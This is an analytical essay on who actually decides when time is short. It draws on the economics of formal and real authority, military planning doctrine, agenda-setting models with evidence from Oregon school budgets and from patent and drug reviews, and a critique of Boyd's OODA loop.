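# Who decides when time is short: decision tempo, prepared plans and delegated authority

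## Where a decision goes when there is no time to make it

In most organisations, one person has the right to make a decision and other people prepare it. A general has a staff, a minister has officials, and a chief executive has division heads. This works well enough when the person in charge has time to study the others' work. When there isn't enough time, that person still signs the decision, but someone else may have actually made it. Armies address this problem in their planning manuals, and economists who study organisations have developed terms for it.

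In an invented case, a brigade commander returns to headquarters at 5:30 in the morning after two days with a battalion at the front. Her brigade has to cross a river, and in those two days her staff has finished only one plan, which puts the bridge at a northern site. The engineers need the order by 6:00, because after that the bridging equipment goes to a neighbouring brigade. The commander reads the summary, asks about fuel and the reserve, gets sensible answers and signs at 5:56. It is hard to say who decided that the brigade would cross in the north.

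On paper, the brigade commander made the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. Their examples are civilian: shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. The commander held formal authority throughout, but her staff had real authority over the site because they proposed the northern one and she could not learn enough in half an hour to prefer another.

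In this case, the commander is the decision-maker, the person who holds formal authority and answers for the result. Her staff are the planners, a term that covers any person, staff or machine that works out options and proposes them. They gave her only one course of action, which is a complete way of carrying out the mission, detailed enough to compare with others. The deadline was 6:00. The default, which is what happens if nobody decides before the deadline, was that the brigade would stay on its own bank and lose the bridge.

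Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without having learned enough to reject or change it. Aghion and Tirole treat it as sensible behaviour. In their account, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows little about the alternatives, she may replace the proposal with something worse. She therefore accepts it if the subordinate's aims are reasonably close to her own. The brigade commander was in much the same position. At 5:50 she could have used the map to move the bridge south, but nobody had reconnoitred that stretch of bank.

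But her default was worse than the one in the economists' account, where doing nothing is always possible and leaves neither side worse off. For the brigade, doing nothing meant losing the bridge, and a decision-maker who faces a bad default has reason to accept a plan she would send back on an ordinary day. People who control the timetable therefore have some control over the decision, even if they never work on the plan. If the staff had briefed her by radio the evening before, she could have asked for a southern option. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the annual report or the thesis if they wait for the documents before getting involved.

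The signature does not show where real authority lay. If the commander had walked both sites herself on the first day and preferred the north, she would have signed the same page at the same minute, but the choice would have been hers. A long record of approvals is just as ambiguous. The forum post *Rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where whoever makes the proposals holds the true power, from a powerful one, where the chance of a refusal keeps that person from proposing anything the superior would dislike. Perhaps the brigade's staff included a strong reserve only because this commander had once thrown out a plan without one. She would then have controlled that part of the plan without mentioning it. But this control extends only to faults she could find in half an hour, such as a missing reserve, which shows up on the first page, and not to a bad estimate of the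 river's current deep in an engineering annex.

### How a headquarters divides the work

The U.S. Army's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940) opens with the rule that the commander alone answers to the superior for all that the unit does or fails to do, and cannot shift this responsibility to the staff or to subordinate commanders. Staff officers have correspondingly narrow powers. According to *Staff Positions* (2014), an extract from a later edition of the manual, a coordinating staff officer may advise, plan and coordinate within one field, such as intelligence or logistics, but authority to act on specific matters has to come from the commander.

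The staff's influence comes from doing the planning, which takes a lot of work. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026), the manual for units with staffs, divides planning into six steps: framing the problem, developing courses of action, war-gaming them, comparing them and deciding, writing the order, and handing the plan over to the people who will carry it out. The commander begins by setting out the purpose of the operation and a broad approach. Planners turn this into courses of action and check that each one would accomplish the task, fit the time and resources available, be worth the likely losses, differ from the others and cover the whole mission. The commander reviews rough versions early, so that the staff don't refine one he or she will never choose, and sets the criteria for the later comparison.

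The planners then play each course against officers who act as the enemy, and correct the flaws they find. The commander chooses only after that, and may select one course, change it, combine parts of several, or discard them all and send the staff back to work. The staff writes up the result. The commander reviews and signs the basic order but does not have to sign every annex.

Headquarters sends subordinate commanders a short early notice, called a warning order, and they begin planning their own part while the staff above them is still working on the whole. Once they have the finished order, they explain to the commander how they will carry it out. During the operation, they act with whatever freedom the order leaves them.

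The Marine Corps uses General Douglas MacArthur's 1950 landing at Inchon, Korea, as an example. MacArthur supplied the concept, a landing by two divisions behind the enemy's lines. His staff developed several courses of action and found that landing at Inchon offered the greatest strategic advantage but also carried the greatest operational risk. MacArthur accepted the risk, and the staff worked out the details, including how to use Kunsan, a rejected landing site, to deceive the enemy. Although the staff did most of the planning, MacArthur kept firm control of the decision because the concept was his and he knew what risk he was accepting.

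The hypothetical brigade commander missed nearly all of these chances to shape the decision. She gave no guidance on the site, saw no rough versions, named no criteria and was involved only in the final signature. Under severe time pressure, the U.S. Marine Corps allows a commander to direct the staff to prepare a single course of action, but her staff made that choice for her. She also could not have understood the order as well as the people who wrote it. The Marine Corps warns that only the small group that wrote an order understands it well at first, so it treats the handover to everyone else as a separate planning step.

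### Where real authority can move

When time is short, real authority can pass from the decision-maker to the planner in the room, to the people who wrote and approved a plan in advance, or to a subordinate who is allowed to act without asking. There are reasonable arguments for each, and a careful decision-maker may knowingly agree to any of them.

In his memorandum *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Lerch (1942) describes the shift of decisions to the planner almost as an ideal. He told staff officers in the office of the U.S. Army's Provost Marshal General to bring their chief a "single proposed action" in finished form, which the chief would merely approve or disapprove. They were not to consult the chief about details, however perplexing, and the chief would adopt their views by signing. Lerch had ordinary office work in mind, but an emergency can produce the same arrangement without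 anybody ordering it.

Lerch had a good reason for this. The staff officer would do more work, but the chief would have more freedom and be protected from half-baked ideas and voluminous memoranda. Planners who expect their plan to go through may also put more effort into it, since real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's account, encourages initiative. But the chief doesn't see the options that the planner considered and dropped. A planner may recommend a project because it offers better career prospects or takes less effort to carry out, and a chief who receives only one paper has little to compare it with. As a safeguard, Lerch wanted officers to ask themselves whether, as chief, they would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on it. This may well improve the paper, but it doesn't give the chief any more information.

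When a decision-maker uses a prepared option, a plan that exists before anyone needs it, real authority shifts to the people who wrote the plan. A Marine expeditionary unit can begin a task within six hours because it planned and rehearsed likely missions, such as disaster relief or the evacuation of civilians, in training before it deployed. When the call comes, the unit plans only what is specific to the situation. Prepared plans are attractive because the people who wrote them had more time, could rehearse them and find the mistakes, and were not under fire.

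A decision-maker who uses a prepared plan gives up some of the fit between the plan and the circumstances. The planners had to guess what those circumstances would be, and some of the people who knew the reasons for the plan may have since changed jobs. The notes to *MCDP 5*, the Marine Corps' general manual on planning, give some evidence of how fast plans age. They include the results of a 1994 study of the U.S. Army, published by the firm Evidence Based Research, which found that division and brigade plans lasted only about 65 per cent as long as intended, and that about 58 per cent of a plan's elements survived for the intended period. These plans were in use, and a plan kept in reserve may do better or worse. A rehearsed outline for an evacuation has fewer details that can go wrong than a full brigade order, but it has had longer to become outdated.

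Decisions move downward through delegated authority, which is permission for a subordinate or a machine to act within stated limits without asking first. *The Army High Command Before Pearl Harbor* records that U.S. Army doctrine before the Second World War let general staff officers in the field make decisions in the commander's name in an emergency, on specific instruction, or where established policy already dictated the answer. A commander accepts this because asking the top and waiting for a reply may take longer than events allow, and because the subordinate may know more about the matter. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find out the right answer.

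A commander who delegates a decision gives up control over the choice. The subordinate may not see, or much care, how the decision affects neighbouring units. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies have traditionally centralised long-term investment and union bargaining, where one division's decision would affect the rest, and have very often left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. A commander who signs a planner's proposal or uses a prepared option loses control of the content but keeps the whole right to decide, whereas one who delegates hands over part of that right. The delegating commander remains responsible, and under the rule in the *Staff Officers' Field Manual* she may have to answer for an act that she neither chose nor heard about in time.

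A single order can involve all of this. In the order the brigade commander signed at 5:56, the staff had chosen the crossing site, the artillery would fire under standing procedures from the year before, and a battalion commander at the water's edge had permission to halt the crossing if the current ran too fast.

Authority can also move up to a small group at the top, which students of organisations call centralisation. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy worked out the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a committee of about fifteen people. A leader may prefer such a group because it can meet at once and keep a secret, and because it leaves the gravest decisions with the people who will answer for them. But the leader then decides without hearing what people outside the group know, and those people have to wait for instructions.

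When time is shortest, the group that decides may be one person. The Marine Corps Association's *Planning the Battalion Attack* orders planning methods from slowest to fastest: the full staff process, a rapid version of it, a quick joint effort in which the staff identifies and tests one course of action, and a decision by the commander alone, who recognises the kind of situation it is. So a shortage of time does not always favour the planner. The brigade's staff had real authority at 5:30 because it had a finished plan and the commander had none. If the crossing had first come up at 5:30, with no plan prepared, she would probably have picked a site herself.

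## How long a decision-maker can examine a plan before signing it

The brigade commander had just under half an hour to examine a finished plan. She could have used all of it to look for a better one, or signed at once and let the engineers start early. The wiser choice depends on how good the plan probably was, how likely she was to improve on it, and how much harm the delay would do. Aghion and Tirole model these considerations, first without time pressure and then with it.

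In the model, a decision-maker (the principal) and a planner (the agent) face several possible projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would be so bad for one or the other that neither wants to choose without information. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. If the principal learns the values, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither learns them, they choose none.

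Suppose that the best project is worth 1 to the principal and that the agent's favourite gives her, on average, a share a of that. The share is high when the two want much the same thing. If her chance of learning the values is E and his is e, she can expect

E + (1 − E) × e × a

before subtracting the cost of her own effort. With a = 0.8 and e = 0.9, a principal who has an even chance of informing herself expects 0.86. If other work cuts that chance to one in ten, she expects about 0.75. But the agent now has more reason to exert himself, because she will rarely overrule him, and if he becomes certain to learn the values, her expectation recovers to 0.82. In this example she still loses a little. In general, Aghion and Tirole leave open whether a busier principal ends up better or worse off.

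### When to stop examining

In the model of urgency, the agent has already proposed a plan, and the principal can only now begin to examine it. The example is a new product that will sell until a better one replaces it. *T* is the time from the proposal to the end of the opportunity. The principal earns nothing until she starts a project. From then on, the best plan earns its full value every hour, and the agent's plan earns a fraction *a* of that value. She can't check the agent's claims directly, so she has to search for the best plan herself and decide when to give up and sign his.

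One more hour of examination costs her an hour of the agent's plan, which is worth a. In return, she has some chance, L, of finding the best plan in that hour, which would improve every remaining hour by 1 − a. She should therefore continue as long as (1 − a) × L × the hours remaining is greater than a. The two sides balance when a/((1 − a)L) hours remain, so she should examine the plan for

T − a/((1 − a)L)

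hours, or not at all if that number is negative. This version ignores discounting, which would make later gains count for less. Strictly speaking, L is a rate: L = 1 means that she needs an hour on average to find the best plan, and has a 63 per cent chance of finding it within the first hour.

With a = 0.8 and L = 1, she should stop when four hours remain.

| Hours until the opportunity ends | Hours of examination | Chance of signing uninformed | Average gain over signing at once |
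|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | under 1% | 13% |
| 6 | 2 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 100% | none |

When the available time falls from ten hours to six, all four lost hours come out of the examination. This is partly because L is held constant, which is a simplification. Aghion and Tirole assume that the chance of a discovery falls as the examination goes on, presumably because people look in the most likely places first. An hour lost from T then takes less than an hour from the examination, and the rest comes out of the time for carrying out the plan. Their main result, that the principal is more likely to rubber-stamp a more urgent decision, holds in both versions.

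The formula is sensitive to how far the decision-maker trusts the planner. If a is 0.95, she should sign at once with as many as 19 hours left, but if a is 0.5, she should keep looking until the last hour. She should also sign sooner if she is slower at finding the best plan, which may seem backwards. If she needs two hours on average to find it, she should sign at once when eight hours remain, because her examination uses up time and yields little.

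In the model, value falls hour by hour, but the brigade commander would have lost the bridge all at once at 6:00. If signing at 5:31 brought no advantage over signing at 5:56, she was right to keep asking questions until the last safe minute. Even then, at L = 1, she would still have had a 61 per cent chance of signing uninformed after half an hour. Most real deadlines probably fall between these two cases, since signing early usually gives somebody more time to prepare.

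### When the plan may do harm

All of this assumes that an unexamined plan is, on average, better than no plan. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote how much depends on this. In their model, an uninformed principal loses all influence because she prefers even a plan that suits her badly to doing nothing. They change the example so that one of the projects would cost her money and the agent can prove which one it is. She can now refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. She still doesn't know whether it is the best, but her formal authority gives her some protection. In the same way, the brigade commander could have refused to sign until an engineer showed her the measurements of the river's current, which would have taken a few minutes.

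Often nobody can supply such proof. Suppose a plan has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 an hour and a 20 per cent chance of losing 30 an hour. It gains 2 an hour on average, so signing it without examining it is better than doing nothing. A decision-maker who knew which kind of plan she had would sign only the good ones and average 8 an hour. The unexamined plan gives her a quarter of that, so a = 0.25. With L = 1 as before, the formula shows that she should keep examining the plan until 20 minutes before the end, compared with four hours before the end in the earlier case.

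If the possible loss is 50 an hour, the average falls to −2. She should refuse any plan she has not examined, unless she can stop it with little loss once it has begun. Under these conditions a shortage of time leads to refusals, so the planner has a strong reason to submit plans early.

In a later model, from Orzach and Quist's *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (2024), the decision-maker examines plans to catch bad ones. The planner's ideas are good on average for both sides, but some would harm one or both of them. As in the older model, a decision-maker who has learned nothing approves what the planner proposes. Unlike in the older model, more examination makes the planner work harder when the two sides' interests are close enough and information is valuable enough, because it also saves him from ideas that he would regret. The paper's example is Apple under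 Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box, and whose designers often described his interventions as motivating. In such a team, haste could reduce the planner's effort as well as the decision-maker's control, and the partial recovery in the first example would not happen.

### Less time at the patent office

The closest field test of the urgency result comes from the U.S. Patent Office, where examiners get less time to review each application when they are promoted. They spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, and each step up the pay scale cuts the time allowed by 10 to 15 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors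 generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not be getting better inventions. Some other promotions and pay rises leave the hours unchanged, which helps separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

Patent examiners in the highest grade compared get roughly half as much time to review an application as those in the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman found that this reduction in time raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness objections, which take especially long to prepare. Owners of the additional patents were less likely to win the same protection in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application, which suggests that these patents were weaker. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall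 grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time as those in the lowest grade.

The effect depends on how hard the faults are to find. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or the way a patient takes it. After a promotion, which reduces an examiner's time per application, the share of the examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search because a chemical structure defines the invention, showed no such effect. When the US office gave all its examiners two more hours per application in 2010, the secondary patents improved. Promotions also did more damage where the examiner could not have seen a European search report,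 which suggests that somebody else's careful check can make up for some of the missing time.

These examiners approve by default for a different reason than the principal in the model does. U.S. law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. The principal approves an unexamined plan because she expects to gain from it. The patent studies are therefore good evidence that people with less time examine less and fall back more often on the default, but weaker evidence that a hurried decision-maker trusts the planner. If the law had presumed applications invalid, the same loss of hours might well have led to more refusals.

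Evidence on drug approvals is more doubtful. A 1992 law set deadlines for the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's reviews and tied some of the agency's funding to meeting them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. For urgent drugs with a six-month limit, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent safety notice on the label.

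Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the safety results in *Time Enough for Safety*, correcting what they considered clear errors in the data and adding factors that the first study had left out. After these changes, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The rush before the deadline is therefore better established than the harm to patients, which remains an open question.

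### Proposals that arrive late

So far the planner has proposed as soon as he was ready. Aghion and Tirole remark, without working it out formally, that he may do better to wait if his aims differ from the decision-maker's. Waiting delays his plan but gives her less time to find a reason to overrule him. If she would choose his plan anyway, he gains nothing by waiting.

In the example with a = 0.8 and L = 1, the planner has a strong incentive to delay his proposal. If he proposes with ten hours left, the decision-maker examines for six hours and almost certainly finds the plan that she prefers. If he waits those six hours, she signs his plan as soon as he proposes it. His plan would have started at the six-hour mark in either case, so he loses no time by waiting in this simple version. When the chance of a discovery falls during an examination, as Aghion and Tirole assume, waiting makes his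 plan start somewhat later.

A decision-maker who knows this should be suspicious of a late plan. If lateness makes her lower a from 0.8 to 0.5, then with four hours left she should examine the plan for three hours instead of signing at once. She would then have only a 5 per cent chance of signing uninformed, and the planner's delay would have made her pay more attention to his plan.

Plans are also late for innocent reasons, such as an unexpected enemy move or a good staff taking longer to check its work. Lateness is evidence of a planner's motives only if the planner could have presented the plan sooner, so it helps to ask when he first had a workable version and why he didn't show it then. A staff that expects this question is also more likely to bring rough drafts early.

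### One plan or the default

In the models above, the planner has power because the decision-maker doesn't know enough, but a planner can also have power over someone who knows everything about the plan. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers a public body, such as a school board, that puts a single budget to the voters. The voters can accept or reject the budget but can't change it. If they reject it, a legal rule determines what the body gets. The body wants the largest budget that will pass.

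The same reasoning works for one decision-maker. Suppose she thinks 10 is the right amount to spend and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the default is 8, it misses her ideal by 2, so she will accept any proposal up to 12, and a planner who wants as much as possible will ask for 12. If delay then worsens the default to 2, she will accept anything up to 18, even though she has read every page and still thinks 10 is right. If the default were already 10 or more, the planner could not get her to approve anything above it.

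Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, voters will pass a budget they all consider too large. Yet as long as a new bridge is worth building, the condition of the old one should not affect the new one's ideal size.

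Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument to bills then before the U.S. Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Supporters hoped to eliminate waste, but a harsh default can favour the planner even when it looks like strict control. Romer and Rosenthal thought the bills could make agencies stronger, because an overloaded committee would have to choose between the agency's figure and closing a programme that most members wanted to keep.

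Unlike a voter, a commander may amend the plan. But amending it takes time and knowledge, so with five minutes left she can do little more than accept or reject it, as a voter would. Extra time helps her against this kind of planner only if she can use it to obtain another proposal or improve the default, rather than to read the same plan more carefully.

The decision-maker's position is worse if she is also uninformed. Lupia (1992) showed that under certain conditions, any uncertainty among the voters lets a sole proposer make them choose between the default and the proposer's own favourite policy. The planner in the example has a reason to stop at 12 only if the decision-maker can tell 12 from 18.

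Repeated proposals can remove the protection that a good default gives. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a proposer who puts a series of policies to a legislature, with each one that passes becoming the default for the next vote. Under fairly broad conditions on members' preferences, the proposer always ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever the initial default. The result applies to groups, where different members can form the majority at each step. A committee that approves a plan in instalments therefore has reason to be careful, whereas a single decision-maker can't end up worse off than she started if she understands each proposal and accepts only improvements.

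### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon school districts provided a test of the take-it-or-leave-it model. Many could not run their schools on the money they were allowed to raise without a vote. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year, and that some schools had closed after voters refused.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied the 1971 budget votes in 111 districts, allowing for differences in income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of pupils per family. It estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Where the default budget was just below that level, the proposed budgets were 14.3 per cent higher than where it was just above.

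The default that mattered was what voters believed would happen if they refused. A district would still have received state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, but Ladha and colleagues found that people voted as if this aid did not exist. In many districts, voters must have thought a refusal would close the schools, although there was enough money to keep them open. Officials could therefore ask for more.

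The boards did not concede much when they lost. Voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first budget. For the second vote, officials proposed the same figure in 16 of those districts and a slightly higher one in three. All 42 districts had passed a budget by the fourth vote. In some places the number of votes against fell even though many more people voted. Ladha and colleagues take this as a hint that opponents changed their minds as closure came nearer, though different people may have turned out each time.

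Districts with a low default may also have differed from the others in ways the study missed, so a change in the law gives better evidence. In 1987 Oregon introduced a "safety net" that let a district keep at least the previous year's spending if voters refused its proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to test the theory again and found that it sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. The change improved the default without giving voters more time or any more right to amend the proposal.

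### Two questions to ask before reading

A decision-maker should therefore ask, before she reads the plan, what will happen if she signs nothing, and when. If she reads the plan first, she is likely to compare it with the default the planner describes, and Oregon's voters lost out because they thought the default was worse than it legally was. The answer should be in the same terms as the plan, such as days lost or expected casualties, and should come, where possible, from somebody who did not write the plan.

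The deadline needs the same treatment, because planners often give the time at which they would like an answer, which may be earlier than the time at which they need one. In the example with a = 0.8, if a decision-maker discovers that she has ten hours instead of six, she can examine the plan for six hours instead of two, and her chance of signing uninformed drops from 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent. At 5:30 the brigade commander could have called the neighbouring brigade and asked when it would actually start using the bridging equipment. If the answer had been 8:00, she could have asked her superiors to let her keep the equipment a little longer and sent an engineer to look at the southern bank. If losing the bridge had meant crossing a day later with few extra casualties, she could have sent the plan back.

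## Whether deciding faster wins: the OODA loop argument

The brigade commander's deadline came from another brigade, so she could have called to check it. An enemy doesn't announce deadlines, so a commander in a fight has to guess how long a decision can wait. Many officers assume it can't wait long because they believe the side that decides faster wins. That belief comes mainly from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, and his OODA loop, which describes conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If the belief is right, a commander may do well to sign a plan she has barely examined.

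### Boyd's case for speed

Boyd published almost nothing and spread his ideas through briefings. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) transcribes several, including one he gave to Marine officers at Quantico, Virginia, in 1989. He began with aircraft. In the 1970s, when the Air Force was choosing between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, he made several teams use computer simulations to predict which was better before they saw the flight data. The teams were right in some areas and wrong in others. Boyd concluded that the simulations had left out how quickly a pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to another.

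He saw the same quality in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb and accelerate better than the American F-86. But the F-86 pilot could see more through his bubble canopy, and his hydraulic controls let him reverse a turn before the MiG could follow. After a few reversals, the MiG would end up in front of his guns.

Boyd generalised from pilots to anyone in a conflict. Each side observes what is happening and orients, meaning it forms a picture of the situation from what it sees and its earlier training and experience. Then it decides, acts, and observes the result. A side that does all this faster than its opponent gets "inside" the opponent's loop, in Boyd's phrase, and becomes unpredictable. The opponent keeps responding to situations that have already passed. Boyd compared this to working for a boss who assigns a second urgent job halfway through the first, then a third,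 and won't take any of them back. He said people in that position start to break down, particularly if their lives are at stake.

Suppose Blue takes two hours to complete the loop, Red takes six, and each moves its main force at the end of every cycle. At midnight Red's scouts find Blue's tanks in a village, and Red prepares to attack the village at 6:00. Blue moves out at 2:00 and moves again at 4:00, so Red attacks a place that Blue left four hours earlier. Red's staff may have made no mistake, but their plan was out of date before Red carried it out.

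Blue does much better, because Red stays put for six hours at a time. In two cycles out of three, Blue can find Red and strike before Red moves. If one side needs C hours for a cycle and the other changes the situation every D hours, the share of the first side's actions that still fit the situation is

1 − C/D

or zero if C is at least as long as D.

| Blue's cycle | Red's cycle | Blue's actions that still fit | Red's actions that still fit |
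|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 67% | none |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 33% | none |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 33% | none |
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 67% | none |

Halving its cycle to three hours helps Red only because it spoils more of Blue's plans. Red's own plans are still always late. The example assumes that every move makes the other side's plan useless, which is the most favourable case for speed. A plan to shell a whole valley would still work after the enemy had moved several times within it.

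In the last row, Blue takes four hours and does as well as it did with two, because Red has slowed down. Boyd summarized his argument as "Compress own time, stretch out his". When an officer at Quantico remarked that the argument did not require acting first, Boyd agreed. He said he could be slow as long as he slowed his opponent even more, and he thought the guerrillas in Vietnam had done this to the Americans.

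Which of these a side chooses matters a great deal to the person who has to sign the plan. If Blue's staff need 90 minutes of each cycle to write the plan and send out the orders, a two-hour cycle leaves their commander 30 minutes to examine it, and a four-hour cycle leaves her two and a half hours. A deception that doubles Red's cycle would therefore give her five times as long to think, without worsening Blue's result in the table.

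Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, goes further in *Speed versus Quickness*. He imagines a side that spends months persuading its opponent to expect an attack in the wrong place. When the attack comes, the opponent, who has the faster loop, rushes in the wrong direction. His rough parallel is the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General George Patton to suggest a landing near Calais, and they read German codes to see whether the Germans believed it. Although German units generally reacted faster in battle, the Germans held back their tank reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. Six months later the Germans organised their Ardennes offensive over secure land lines and took the Allies by surprise.

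### Acting without an explicit decision

In 1989 Boyd still described the loop as a plain sequence. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he found in the early 1990s that a simple circle was inadequate for his last briefing, and he sketched many alternatives before settling on a replacement. That diagram, which dates from 1995, has orientation at its centre, shaped by inherited traits, culture, previous experience and new information. *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes "implicit guidance and control" as running from orientation straight to observation and action. The path to action bypasses the decision step, as when a driver brakes for a child in the road without comparing courses of action.

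Chet Richards turned Boyd's pencil draft of the diagram into a computer graphic and edits the website that published Spinney's note. He thinks the diagram is largely about training. People don't have time to practise for everything, so they have to choose which responses to make automatic and keep adding to them as circumstances change.

If fast action comes mostly from habit, the people who formed the habit have the real authority over it. A platoon that charges into an ambush within seconds is following a choice that instructors and manual writers may have made years before. Its commander has formal authority over the charge and may well approve of it, but she could influence it only beforehand, when she decided what the platoon would practise.

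Shared plans have a similar effect. Boyd wanted units to share enough training, trust and purpose to work together with few orders. He expected lower levels to move quickly within a slower rhythm set at the top, and wanted senior commanders to resist the urge to know everything and interfere. A general who accepts this gets more time to think about the whole campaign but has to let others settle most of the details.

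Trained responses go wrong when the situation differs from the training and nobody notices. Orientation also affects what people look for, so they tend to keep a mistaken picture even when the facts contradict it. Spinney and his colleagues called this "incestuous amplification". In his introduction to the transcripts, Osinga draws on Boyd to recommend keeping several ways of reading a situation, bringing in people with different backgrounds, and checking expectations before and during an operation. These steps take time, and a commander who cares only about a shorter cycle will be tempted to skip them.

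### From the cockpit to the army

In *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, Kratman, a former U.S. Army infantry officer, recalls a sword lesson from around 1979. He says he was going through the decision loop much faster than his instructor, but the instructor still hit him on the head. He also thinks a duel is a very poor model for a ground war. A pilot who loses a leg is almost always out of the fight, whereas a general who loses one per cent of his corps asks for replacements and carries on. A pilot can also move his hand at once, while a general depends on cautious subordinates and frightened soldiers to carry out his orders, slowed by mud, and often can't see the enemy at all.

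This weakens the case for fast decisions in particular. If a division needs two hours to decide and ten hours to move, halving the decision time shortens the whole cycle by only about 8 per cent. The commander may give up half her time for examining the plan and gain very little tempo.

Another critic, the British officer J. P. Storr, objected that armies have no single loop, because people at many levels make decisions at the same time. Osinga replies that Boyd knew this. Boyd gave each level its own cycle, longer towards the top, and recommended going through the cycle faster mainly for tactics. On this reading, the aim in strategy is to stay able to adapt while the opponent loses that ability, and isolating an enemy from its allies may achieve more than deciding sooner.

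I find no better defence of Boyd than this one, but it gives up much of what his readers took from him.

Kratman quotes a footnote from the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* that gives the simpler version of the argument, in which whoever consistently completes the OODA cycle faster gains an advantage that grows each time. On Osinga's reading, Boyd would accept this for a dogfight or a skirmish but would want to know much more before applying it to a campaign.

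### Acting before the last action has worked

The simple loop also leaves out delays. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) repeats the criticism that this omission makes speed look like the goal, and prefers the researcher Brehmer's "dynamic" version, which includes them.

Suppose a commander finds at midnight that a bridge needs three more companies. She sends three, but they take five hours to arrive. She reviews the situation every two hours, and at 2:00 and 4:00 the map still shows the bridge three companies short, so she sends three more each time. She has now sent nine companies when the bridge needed three, and has taken the extra six from places that may need them. If she had reviewed the map every six hours, she would have sent the right number.

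A careful commander would avoid this by keeping count of what she had already ordered. That is easy enough with companies on a road, but much harder with the effect of an air strike on enemy morale or of a threat on a foreign government, because nobody knows how much of the effect is still to come. If she acts again before the first result appears, she is partly guessing, however fast her staff work.

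### The right moment

Luft (2023), a Canadian lieutenant-colonel, argues in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that officers who concentrate on speed neglect timing. NATO defines tempo as the rate of military action relative to the enemy, and Luft takes this to include rhythm as well as speed. A boxer is most vulnerable between a jab and the punch that follows it, so an opponent who wants to interrupt him has to strike in that gap.

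Luft's historical examples include General MacArthur, who hurried his forces into North Korea in the months after the landing at Inchon. This drew China into the war and led to several defeats in November and December 1950. A slower advance might have brought China in anyway, so the case is suggestive at best.

Boyd's defenders largely agree about timing. Osinga notes that an opponent can learn to expect constant speed, like any other pattern, and that a side does better to vary its rhythm. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, adds that U.S. joint doctrine lets commanders slow down when this helps them, and that insurgents can keep the initiative at a slow tempo by outlasting their enemy.

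Still, good timing often depends on being able to move fast. A force that needs ten hours to start an attack can't use an opening that lasts one hour. It would benefit from having a plan ready, which is different from making every decision as early as possible.

### How good the evidence is

Boyd did not formally test his theory. Osinga, who admires him, concedes that Boyd relied on secondary histories and chose examples that suited his argument, though he also discussed how opponents had defeated the methods he favoured.

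Kratman disputes the eight battles and campaigns that William Lind, who popularised Boyd's ideas, cites in his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook*. One is Leuctra, where the Thebans beat the Spartans in 371 BC. The Theban commander, Epaminondas, massed his left wing fifty ranks deep and broke the best Spartan troops before his weaker centre and right had to fight. Men can't march in such a formation without practice, so Kratman argues that Epaminondas had made the important choices beforehand and that his last decision on the field was to advance. If so, Leuctra is better evidence for preparing a plan than for deciding quickly.

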